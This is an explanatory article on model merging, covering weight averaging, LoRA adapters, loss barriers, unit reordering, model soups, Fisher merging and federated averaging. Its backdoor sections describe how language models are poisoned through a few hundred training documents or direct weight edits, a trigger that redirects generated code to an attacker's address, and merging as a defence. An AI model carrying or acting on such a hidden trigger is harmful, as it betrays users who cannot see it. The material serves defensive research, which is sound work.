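# Model merging as a post-training technique and as a defence against poisoned models

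## What model merging is, and what a poisoned model is

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers adjusted during training. It usually involves no further training. Language model developers use it to combine skills from separate training runs in one model. Since 2024, some security researchers have also used it to defend against poisoned models, which behave normally until an input contains a secret trigger and then do what an attacker wants.

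### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a score for every word that could come next. It computes the output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. Many language models that people download and run themselves have around 8 billion weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong the output is (the loss) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training does not change the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the size of each table of weights. If two networks have the same architecture, each weight in one corresponds to the weight at the same position in the other.

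Language models are usually trained in stages. Pre-training, the most expensive stage, uses an enormous body of general text to produce a base model. Fine-tuning continues training a copy of the base model on a much smaller dataset, such as computer code or questions with good answers. The fine-tuned model has the same structure as the base model, but the numbers in it are slightly different.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a cheaper way. It freezes the base model and trains a small addition to each large table of weights. If the frozen table is W₀, the fine-tuned layer uses

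W = W₀ + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of the width of a large table and 8 as the narrow dimension. A square table of that width holds 16,777,216 weights. B and A together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, LoRA can cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000. The small tables for all the layers make up an adapter, which people can share as a file of its own. Anyone who has the base model can multiply B by A, add the product to W₀, and get an ordinary network that runs no slower than before. Practitioners call this step merging as well, which is confusing: it joins an adapter to its own base model, whereas model merging joins several fine-tuned models to each other.

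### The arithmetic

The simplest merge is the mean. For n models with weights θ₁ to θₙ,

θ(merged) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n,

and a program works this out separately for every position. If some weight is 0.30 in one model, 0.10 in another and 0.20 in a third, the merged model gets 0.20. A slightly more general version multiplies each model by its own merging coefficient before adding, so that one model can count for more than another.

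The models must have the same architecture so that their weights line up. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to convert models with different architectures to a common one first, but this often requires another training run. Even among models with the same architecture, averaging works far more reliably when they were fine-tuned from one base model, because fine-tuning leaves their weights close together. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), distinguishes several uses for such models. A developer can average several fine-tuning runs on one task instead of keeping only the best run, or average a specialist model with its base model to recover general skills that fine-tuning weakened. The most popular use among hobbyists and open-source developers is to merge models with different skills, such as one that writes code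 and one that speaks Japanese, in the hope of getting a model that can code in Japanese.

Averaging adapters' products BA generally gives a different result from averaging B and A separately and then multiplying the means. For example, if B and A are single numbers, one adapter might have B = 1 and A = 3, and another B = 3 and A = 1. Both products are 3, so their mean is 3, but averaging B and A separately gives 2 × 2 = 4. Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, tried both methods on a library of adapters with the same starting point. Averaging the products worked slightly better, but the difference was so small that they used separate averaging, which takes less computation, for everything else.

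### Ensembles, joint training and distillation

Three older methods combine the abilities of several models in one system. Suppose a team has five fine-tuned models of 8 billion weights each.

An ensemble keeps all five models, runs every input through each of them and combines the outputs, for instance by averaging their next-word probabilities. Its 40 billion weights take 80 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, a common storage format. A merged model has 8 billion weights, takes 16 gigabytes and needs one run per input. If the five models are adapters on one base model, the ensemble can store the base model once and save most of the memory, but it still needs five runs per input.

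In joint training, the team fine-tunes a single model on all five datasets combined. The resulting model takes the same resources to run as a merged one. However, someone has to hold all the data at once, and people who publish a fine-tuned model often do not publish its training data.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of existing models, the teachers. It requires inputs, the teachers' outputs on them, and a training run, but not the original datasets.

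| Method | What the team needs to build it | Weights in use | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | The five models | 40 billion | 5 |
| Joint training | All five datasets and a training run | 8 billion | 1 |
| Distillation | The five models, a stock of inputs and a training run | 8 billion | 1 |
| Merging | The five models | 8 billion | 1 |

The table slightly understates the work merging takes. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compares these methods on a small model. Computing a merged model took seconds on an ordinary processor, while a joint training run took up to half an hour on a shared graphics card. But each merged model then needed about a minute of testing, and the study tested 156 of them, because nobody could tell without testing which merges would be good. Training the four specialists also used 13,998 rows of data per pass, compared with 5,544 for the joint run. So merging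 saves work when the specialists already exist, or when new ones keep arriving and a joint model would have to be retrained from scratch each time. A team that has all the data but no models yet gets no obvious saving.

Merging also tends to reduce quality somewhat. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) defines the ideal as a single set of weights that recovers each specialist's performance on its own task. Lotfi and colleagues tested a plain average of ten adapters for Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, and measured its average loss over 256 language tasks. An ensemble of the adapters did clearly better than the merged model. Distilling a tuned ensemble into one model gave slightly better results than the plain ensemble, but took about twice as much training as tuning alone. The merged model did better than a jointly trained one,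 though the jointly trained model used a single adapter for all 256 tasks, which seems like too many for one adapter.

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between merged specialists and a jointly trained model on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. The test was too noisy to detect a difference of one or two tasks, so either approach could still be slightly better.

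### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a sentence, a turn of phrase or, for a model that classifies images, a small patch of pixels. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) gives an example from code generation. A user asks for a program that sends a request to billing.northwind.test. The model writes it correctly unless the prompt contains the attacker's phrase, in which case the program contacts billing.northwind.invalid instead. If this dummy address were replaced with a real one, the attacker would receive whatever the program sends.

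Attackers have two main ways to plant a backdoor. They can poison the training data by adding examples that pair the trigger with the output they want, which the model then learns during ordinary training. They can also change the weights of a finished model directly, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists separately as model poisoning. Bulut mentions models of 8 to 31 billion weights in which editing a few neurons was enough. Both methods produce a poisoned model, and a person who downloads it sees only the weights.

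A few hundred documents can be enough to poison a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included a few bad documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 bad documents but worked at every model size with 250. The poisoned models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. In these experiments, success depended on the number of bad documents rather than their percentage, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean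 data as the smallest. The same pattern held when the bad documents were added during fine-tuning.

However, an attacker does not need to interfere with pre-training to poison a model. Priyadarshini reported in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026) that a security researcher poisoned an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in about an hour for under $100.

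Model files can also carry malware, which merging does not address. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found five malicious ones. In the main campaign, attackers hid a Windows trojan after the end of the weights in the file. They later altered the chat template, the text that software wraps around each prompt, so that the model would print a command to unpack the trojan. A backdoor in the sense used here is in the weights themselves, so a virus scanner cannot detect it.

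### Two measures of a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier of film reviews to label any review containing the trigger as negative. If a tester inserts the trigger into 200 positive reviews and the model labels 190 of them as negative, the attack success rate is 190/200, or 95%. The tester uses only positive reviews because a working model would label negative reviews as negative anyway.

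Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If the same model judges 920 of 1,000 untouched reviews correctly, its clean accuracy is 92%. An attacker wants both the attack success rate and clean accuracy to be high, since a model that performs badly attracts attention, while a defender wants to lower the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy. Neither number is much use alone. For example, a broken model that calls every review positive has an attack success rate of zero.

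An attack success rate of zero is also the wrong target for a working model, because even a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's label. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, measured attack success rate and clean accuracy on SST-2, a standard set of film reviews, for several known attacks. One of them, BadNet, inserts rare words as the trigger. The poisoned model had an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 92.5%, so it looked fine in normal use. A clean model, never trained on the trigger, still gave the attacker's label 8.6% of the time because classifiers make mistakes. For an attack called BITE, the clean model's rate was 41.4%, against 81.5% for the poisoned one. BITE uses trigger words that already lean towards the attacker's label, so even a clean model follows them fairly often. A repair that brought BITE's rate down to 41% would look half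 finished, but it would have removed about all of the poisoning's effect.

For models that write text, researchers have to decide what counts as success. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They defined attack success rate as the share of triggered outputs that switched, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that stayed in English. This clean accuracy does not measure the quality of the English, so it is not comparable with a classifier's accuracy.

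Researchers measure clean accuracy and attack success rate in experiments where they planted the backdoor themselves. Someone who downloads a suspicious model can measure its clean accuracy but not its attack success rate, because that requires knowing the trigger. Bulut points out that testing only a model's outputs reveals a backdoor only if a test input happens to contain the trigger.

### One operation, two jobs

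Merging is attractive as a defence because averaging needs neither the trigger nor the training data. Arora and colleagues averaged the poisoned BadNet model with five others, four of which had different backdoors. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 12.7%, not far above the clean model's 8.6%, and clean accuracy was 93.0%.

Merging is now supposed both to pool what several models have learned and to weaken what an attacker has taught one of them. It is not obvious that one operation can do both. Suppose five models are fine-tuned from the same base model, and one weight rises by 0.5 in one model but doesn't change in the other four. Averaging the models reduces the rise to 0.1, whether the original change helped the model write Japanese or made it respond to a trigger. Merging can therefore serve both purposes only if a fifth of the change is enough to keep a useful skill but too little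 to keep the response to a trigger.

Part of the explanation may be that all six of Arora and colleagues' models had learned to judge film reviews, while each backdoor was in only one of them. That difference is absent when someone merges a coding model with a Japanese-language one, because each useful skill is also in only one model, as a backdoor would be.

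## Checking that two models can be merged

Arora and colleagues averaged six models without losing clean accuracy. Averaging two networks that started training from different random weights usually works much worse. The averaged network often does no better than random guessing, even when both original networks work well.

### Hidden units in a different order

A hidden unit is one of the intermediate numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Take a tiny network with one input, x, and two hidden units. It uses the function relu, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and computes

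relu(x) − relu(−x).

The input weights and output weights are both (1, −1), and the output is always x. For x = 3 the units give 3 and 0, so the output is 3, and for x = −3 they give 0 and 3, so the output is −3.

Swapping the two units changes both the input weights and the output weights to (−1, 1), but the network still computes x. Averaging the two versions position by position gives (0, 0) for both sets of weights, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

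The same swap works in a network of any size. Let W₁ be the table of weights leading into a layer, W₂ the table leading out of it, and P a permutation matrix, which reorders a list. Replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, and reordering any constants the layer adds to match, changes the weights but not the network's output. A layer of n units has n! possible orders. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of possible orders across all layers of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹.

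The order of a network's features depends on its random starting weights. Two networks can learn the same features in different positions, and averaging their weights then blends unrelated features. Models fine-tuned from the same base model inherit its order, so they mostly avoid this problem.

### The loss barrier

To find out whether two models average well, researchers measure the loss along the straight line between their weights. A point on the line is αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, where α runs from 0 to 1 and α = ½ is the plain average. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the loss barrier as

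B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of { loss(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [α · loss(θ₁) + (1 − α) · loss(θ₂)] }.

The part in square brackets is the loss one would expect if it changed steadily from one model to the other. The barrier is the largest rise above that. Two models have linear mode connectivity if

B(θ₁, θ₂) ≈ 0.

The definition of a barrier varies between papers. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) subtracted the mean of the two models' error rates from the highest error rate on the path between them, and treated anything under 2 percentage points as no barrier. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) use loss and subtract the higher of the two models' losses instead. If the error rate climbs steadily from 10% at one model to 30% at the other, Frankle and colleagues' formula gives a barrier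 of 10 points, while Song and Zheng's, applied to the same error rates, gives zero.

### Why closeness helps

Song and Zheng also give a limit on how much worse the midpoint can be:

loss((θ₁ + θ₂)/2) − [loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)]/2 ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

Here ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their parameters. The smoothness constant L is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves. In the worst case, the loss forms an arch between the two models with constant curvature L. If the models are a distance d apart, the top of the arch is (L/2) · (d/2)² = Ld²/8 above the ends.

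In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) measured a distance of 50 between two copies of the image classifier VGG-16 that they had trained from different random weights. If L is 0.1 (an invented value), the midpoint's loss for a pair at a distance of 1 can exceed the pair's mean loss by at most 0.1/8 × 1² = 0.0125. For the VGG-16 pair, the limit is 0.1/8 × 50² = 31.25. A model that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of only about 2.3, so this limit doesn't rule out a merged model that does no better than guessing.

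A merge can still succeed when the limit is high, but the inequality can't guarantee it. L is also hard to estimate for a large network. The inequality explains why models that stay close to a common base model tend to merge well, but it is not much use for testing a particular pair.

### Experiments with a shared start

Garipov and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On the straight line between the two networks in a pair, the error reached 90% for VGG-16, which is what random guessing gives, 80% for a 158-layer ResNet and 66% for a Wide ResNet. They then fixed the two end networks, put one bend in the path between them, and trained the weights at the bend to lower the loss along the whole path. The error stayed nearly constant along these bent paths. So there are networks with low error between the two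 originals, but generally not at their average.

Frankle and colleagues found that starting two networks from the same random weights isn't always enough to remove the barrier. They made two copies of each network with the same starting weights, trained them on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error at 30 points on the line between the two sets of trained weights. Only the smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, showed no barrier. For the others, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing.

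They then trained one network for a while before copying it. After a short period of joint training the barrier disappeared:

| Network | Data | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 passes through the data (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 passes (20%) |

Copies made later have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues tested whether this affected the barriers. They gave copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run after the split, and the barriers were the same.

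Models fine-tuned from the same base share all of their pre-training, which is probably the main reason that merging them works. However, Ainsworth and colleagues note that some fine-tuned models still have a loss barrier between them.

Networks that start from different random weights can also stay mergeable if training regularly moves them towards their mean. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Gervais and colleagues (2023) did this in *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)*, moving each network 1% of the way every ten training steps. The networks remained similar enough to average at the end.

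Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, offer a partial explanation for the effect of shared training. If the effect of a small change in each weight on the output stays constant after the split, the output is a linear function of the weights, so averaging two models' weights gives the same result as averaging their outputs. The merged model then behaves like an ensemble, and ensembles usually do at least as well as their members. When Jeffares and colleagues repeated the ResNet-20 experiment, the barrier vanished at about the time these effects stopped changing much. Pre-training on photographs of house numbers also lowered the barrier on CIFAR-10. But some effects kept changing after the barrier had gone, so the explanation is incomplete.

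### Reordering units before averaging

If the averaged network performs badly because the two networks order their units differently, reordering one to match the other should fix it. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that in networks with enough units per layer, some reordering removes the barrier between almost any two solutions that ordinary training reaches.

Entezari and colleagues could not try every order of the units, so they used simulated annealing, a trial-and-error search. It removed the barrier for some shallow networks on easy data but did little for deep ones, which had much larger barriers to begin with. On handwritten digits, they measured a barrier of 0.017 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.885 for ResNet-18, where 0.9 is about as bad as random guessing. They therefore added an indirect test, randomly shuffling the units of one trained network to produce copies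 that some reordering is certain to make identical again. Across more than 3,000 networks, the barriers between shuffled copies looked much like those between separately trained networks. This fits the conjecture but is fairly weak evidence for deep networks, since the search failed on both kinds of pair. Their theorem covers only untrained networks with one hidden layer and random weights.

Ainsworth and colleagues found three better ways to search. The first runs the same data through both networks and pairs units that respond alike. The second uses no data and pairs units with similar weights, one layer at a time, until no layer improves. In the two-unit example above, this second method would compare the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) with (−1, 1, −1, 1), find that swapping the units makes the networks identical, and swap them back. It runs in seconds to minutes. The third method learns the ordering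 through training, which gave the best results but takes far more computation.

With weight matching, Ainsworth and colleagues got a barrier of zero between two ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, matching reduced the loss barrier by 67%. They also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect. Ordinary training wouldn't produce this pair, so it doesn't refute the conjecture, but it shows that connectivity depends on how the networks were trained as well as their architecture.

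Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found another reason that matched networks average badly. Matched units are similar but not identical, and their activations typically have a correlation of about 0.4. When two such units have equal variance, their average has a variance of

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) × the original = 0.7 × the original.

The variance falls by 30% in the first layer, and the losses build up with depth. In the last layers of the VGG and ResNet-50 networks tested, it was less than a tenth of normal. The units there gave almost the same value for every image, so the network could barely tell images apart.

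REPAIR rescales and shifts each unit in the merged network so that its mean and spread match the average of the two originals. This requires some training data. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, REPAIR removed 90% of the barrier, leaving 1.5 percentage points. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it reduced the barrier that remained after matching from 76 points to 20. Losing 20 points of accuracy is still a poor result, so matching and REPAIR together did not make separately trained networks safe to average on harder data.

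### What later work proved and corrected

*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) extended the theory to trained networks. As Song and Zheng summarise it, two-layer networks that are wide enough have linear mode connectivity with high probability. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, also studied two-layer networks and found that, as width increases, the barrier left after reordering falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

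*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) weakens the best evidence for reordering, which had come from very wide networks. Averaging ResNet-20 models at 32 times their normal width lost 2.7 points of accuracy without reordering and 5.1 with it. For widened VGG-11 models, the losses were 1.3 and 7.0 points. Even shuffling the units at random before averaging did little harm.

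Their explanation is that each trained network uses only a small part of a very wide layer's capacity, and the parts used by two networks hardly interact. The average then contains both networks side by side at reduced strength. Each layer halves the signal, so after ten layers the output is the sum of the two networks' outputs divided by 1,024. The highest-scoring class is the same as for an ensemble, but the scores are so small that the model gives every class nearly the same probability, and its loss is high. Multiplying the scores by a suitable constant fixes this. The effect disappeared when they trained with weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They tested it only on small image datasets. The effect seems unlikely to help someone merge two language models of ordinary width.

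Most of these results are about pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that reordering network B to match A, and C to match A, need not make B and C match each other, so merging many networks needs more care. Ainsworth and colleagues' procedure for several models aligns each one with the mean of the rest. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) says that this mean may itself be a broken network, and proposes merging the models in pairs and then merging the results in pairs.

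The theory is still limited for language models. Song and Zheng list as an open question why models fine-tuned on very different tasks stay connected as well as they do, particularly in models with billions of weights. A developer therefore has to test each pair of models.

### The check in practice

To be merged, two models need the same architecture, including the same activation functions and normalisation. This is checked first because a script can compare these properties from the model files in seconds.

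Language models also need the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces (tokens) and gives each a number. That number selects a row in the model's first table of weights. If "cat" is number 512 in one model and 9,040 in the other, averaging blends the row for "cat" with the row for an unrelated word. This is the same problem as the swapped units, and comparing table shapes won't reveal it because both tables can be the same size.

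The two models must also come from the same release of the base model, not just share its design. Download pages sometimes omit the base model or name the wrong one. A large distance between a model's weights and those of its listed base may mean the listing is wrong. Song and Zheng add that models fine-tuned with similar settings, such as the learning rate, tend to connect better.

If the models pass, the developer builds a few mixtures and measures their error on test data. Entezari and colleagues found that the midpoint alone gave almost exactly the maximum in their experiments, but their pairs had the same training task. For models with different training, the peak may lie elsewhere, so it is worth measuring several points. Here are invented results for two pairs, each with one model at 10% error and one at 8%:

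| Share of the second model | Expected error | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 25% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 24.0% |
| 50% | 9.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| 75% | 8.5% | 8.9% | 22.0% |
| 100% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The first pair has a barrier of 0.4 points, well within Frankle and colleagues' margin of 2. The second has a barrier of 52 points.

When the models have different skills, the developer should repeat the measurement on a test for each skill. A coding model's score will fall as the mixture moves towards a model that can't code, and Entezari and colleagues' formula allows for that by subtracting the expected error at each point. Error above the expected level can come from a barrier or from interference between the skills, and a different merging method may reduce the interference. But if every mixture tested is worse than both original models, as with the second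 pair, changing the merging coefficients is unlikely to help.

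## The original purpose: pooling knowledge without pooling data

Researchers have averaged the weights of neural networks for three main reasons: to get the accuracy of an ensemble without running several models, to reuse existing models, and to learn from data that its owners could not share. The reason for merging limits what a method can require. A team that averages its own training runs has all the training data, while someone who merges downloaded models may have only the weights.

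### The accuracy of an ensemble in one model

Weight averaging began as a way to steady a single training run. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so the weights keep jumping around a good solution instead of settling on it. Ruppert in 1988, and Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, studied averaging the weights over a whole run, which partly cancels out the jumps. The earliest weights can be far from the solution and make the average worse, so some later versions average only the last part of the run (Lakshmanan, 2026, *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*).

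*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea to neural networks and called it stochastic weight averaging. In most of their experiments on small photographs, the researchers trained a network normally for about 75% of the usual time. They then kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, high enough for the weights to keep moving among good solutions, and averaged copies of the weights saved after each pass through the data.

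They wanted to match an ensembling method from Garipov and colleagues, which saves several networks during one training run and averages their predictions. Averaging the weights gives a similar result because the networks are close together. Take weights w₁ to wₙ with mean w̄, and let f(w) be the network's output. Near the mean,

f(wᵢ) ≈ f(w̄) + slope × (wᵢ − w̄),

with an error that depends on the square of the distance from the mean. The differences wᵢ − w̄ add up to zero, so averaging the outputs cancels the slope terms and leaves f(w̄) plus a small squared error. For example, suppose f(w) = w² and two networks have weights 0.9 and 1.1. Their outputs are 0.81 and 1.21, which average 1.01, while a network with the mean weight outputs 1. The two original outputs differ by 0.40, but the ensemble and the averaged network differ by only 0.01.

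On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a Wide ResNet reached 80.8% accuracy with ordinary training, and Garipov and colleagues' ensemble reached 82.3%. Stochastic weight averaging reached 81.5% in the same training time and 82.2% with 50% more training. In another test, Izmailov and colleagues held the learning rate constant from the start. The individual networks were only about 65% accurate, but the network made by averaging their weights reached 81.7%.

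All of these copies come from one training run. In *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, Singh and Jaggi (2019) wanted to merge networks from separate runs, including networks whose owners could not share their data. They lined up similar units and then averaged the networks, three years before Ainsworth and colleagues published their matching methods.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another while keeping the total distance moved as small as possible. Here each unit in a layer of network A starts with an equal share of the material, and each unit in the same layer of network B has to receive an equal share. The distance between two units is greater if their weights or activations are less alike. A unit can split its share, so the two layers can have different widths. If A has four units and B has two, each unit in B might receive the shares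 of two similar units in A. The method averages those two units and then averages the result with B's unit.

Averaging two ResNet-18 networks, each about 93% accurate on CIFAR-10, gave 18.5% accuracy without alignment and 77.0% with it. After more training, the aligned average reached 93.8%, close to the ensemble's 93.9%, but the plain average also recovered, to 93.5%. Alignment mattered more when there were more networks. The plain average of four VGG-11 networks was still at 12.4% after more training, while the aligned average reached 90.9%, slightly above the best of the four. So for networks with different starting weights, the method mostly provided a good starting point for further training. The survey *Deep Model Merging* mentions later extensions to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

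### Model soups

Models fine-tuned from one base model usually don't need alignment, and developers often have many of them. A developer might fine-tune dozens with different learning rates and training lengths to find good settings. Developers usually keep the model that scores best on validation data (labelled examples held back from training) and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the best model with others that would have been discarded.

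Their uniform soup is the mean of all the models. The greedy soup is more selective:

1. Sort the models by validation accuracy and start with the best one.
2. Average the next model with those chosen so far, and test the result on the validation data.
3. Keep the new model if accuracy is at least as high as before. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the rest of the list.

Suppose three models score 80%, 79% and 75% on the validation data. Averaging the first two models gives 81%, so the second stays. Adding the third lowers the score to 80.5%, so the soup is the average of the first two. The greedy soup can't do worse on the validation data than the best single model, because it starts with that model and keeps another only if the score doesn't drop, but it could still do worse on new data.

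Wortsman and colleagues took CLIP, a model pre-trained on pairs of images and text, and fine-tuned 72 copies of it on ImageNet. They also tested the copies on five sets of images, such as sketches, that differ from ImageNet's usual photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | ImageNet | Mean of the five other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
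| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The greedy soup used only five of the 72 models. The uniform soup did slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet. It included some models that were trained with high learning rates and ended up on the far side of a loss barrier. Both soups beat the best single model by about 3 points or more on the unusual images.

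They also fine-tuned 58 copies of ViT-G, a much larger image classifier. The greedy soup averaged 14 of them and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, compared with 90.72% for the model a developer would normally have kept. This beat the previous record of 90.88%. The gain over the single model is small but statistically significant, and it requires no extra training for a developer who has already fine-tuned the copies.

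The evidence for language models was weaker. The test used 32 fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, for each of four text classification tasks. The greedy soup gained 0.7 points on one task, 0.5 on another and nothing on the other two. Unlike ensembles, soups don't improve calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

The models in each of these soups had learned the same task from the same data, so the soup combines different attempts at one skill.

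### Reusing existing models: Fisher merging

Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, addressed a limitation of fine-tuning, which passes skills only from a model to the models fine-tuned from it. If someone improves a base model, everyone who fine-tuned the old version has to fine-tune again to benefit. If someone publishes a model trained on a useful related task, fine-tuning offers no simple way to add what it learned to an existing model. Matena and Raffel transferred skills in these cases by averaging the models' weights. For each weight, their average favours the value from the model that depends on it more.

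One approach to merging treats a trained model as evidence about which weights are good. Training returns one value for each weight, but nearby values might fit the data almost as well. The posterior is the probability distribution over possible weight values, given the data. A merged model should have weights that are probable under every model's posterior.

Ordinary training doesn't produce a posterior, so Matena and Raffel approximate it with a bell curve centred on the trained value θᵢ. The curve is narrow if the model is sensitive to the weight and wide if it isn't. With Fᵢ for this sensitivity, the log-probability of a value θ is

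−½ Fᵢ(θ − θᵢ)² + a constant.

The merged weight maximises the sum of these over all the models, each multiplied by its merging coefficient λᵢ. At the maximum the slope is zero, so λ₁F₁(θ − θ₁) + … + λₙFₙ(θ − θₙ) = 0, and therefore

θ(merged) = (λ₁F₁θ₁ + … + λₙFₙθₙ) / (λ₁F₁ + … + λₙFₙ).

Suppose a weight is 1.0 in one model, with importance 9, and 0 in another, with importance 1. With equal coefficients, the merged weight is (9 × 1.0 + 1 × 0)/(9 + 1) = 0.9, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. If all the importances are equal, the formula gives the plain average, so plain averaging amounts to assuming that every weight matters equally in every model.

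Fisher merging can also keep more of a change found in only one model. In the earlier example, where one of five models raises a weight by 0.5, a plain average raises the merged weight by only 0.1. If the weight has importance 9 in that model and 1 in each of the others, Fisher merging raises it by 9 × 0.5/13, or about 0.35.

A weight's importance is its Fisher information. Estimating it involves running examples through the model, computing how strongly the log-probability of an output responds to a small change in the weight, and averaging the squares of the results. The outputs come from the model's own predictions, so this step needs inputs but no labels. The full Fisher information also has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁶ numbers for a model with 100 million weights. Matena and Raffel kept only the entries for single weights, which ignores how weights act together.

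They first merged sets of five BERT models that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face. On all three tasks, Fisher merging clearly beat plain averaging and came close to an ensemble. Next they tried to improve models for RTE, a small dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, by merging them with models for related tasks. Merging helped with every related task, while training on the related task first sometimes hurt. When the related task was MNLI, a larger dataset of the same kind, training on it first did better than merging.

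Fisher merging had less of an advantage over plain averaging when models for scientific text were merged with models that had seen more text from the same field. On a task about the purpose of citations, the score rose from 70.5 without merging to 72.5 with plain averaging and 73.2 with Fisher merging, but scores varied by about 2 or 3 points between runs. On another task, plain averaging scored 81.7 and Fisher merging 81.3.

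Matena and Raffel estimated that fine-tuning BERT on RTE takes about 6 times as much computation as Fisher merging and 275 times as much as plain averaging. These figures seem to include only one test of the merged model, but Matena and Raffel searched over 50 settings of the coefficients. Counting all 50 tests lowers the ratios to roughly 3 and 5.5. Fine-tuning usually requires trying several settings too, so merging probably still takes less computation.

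### Learning from private data: federated averaging and RegMean

Text people type on their phones is good training data for a model that predicts the next word, but it includes private messages and passwords. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed leaving the data on the phones, an approach they called federated learning. In their method, federated averaging, a server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data and returns the updated model. The server averages the returned models, weighting each by the number of examples it was trained on, and sends out the average for the next round.

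McMahan and colleagues tested the averaging step on pairs of networks, each trained on 600 handwritten digits. The averaged network performed badly when the two started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either original. Federated averaging meets this condition because all the phones start each round from the same model.

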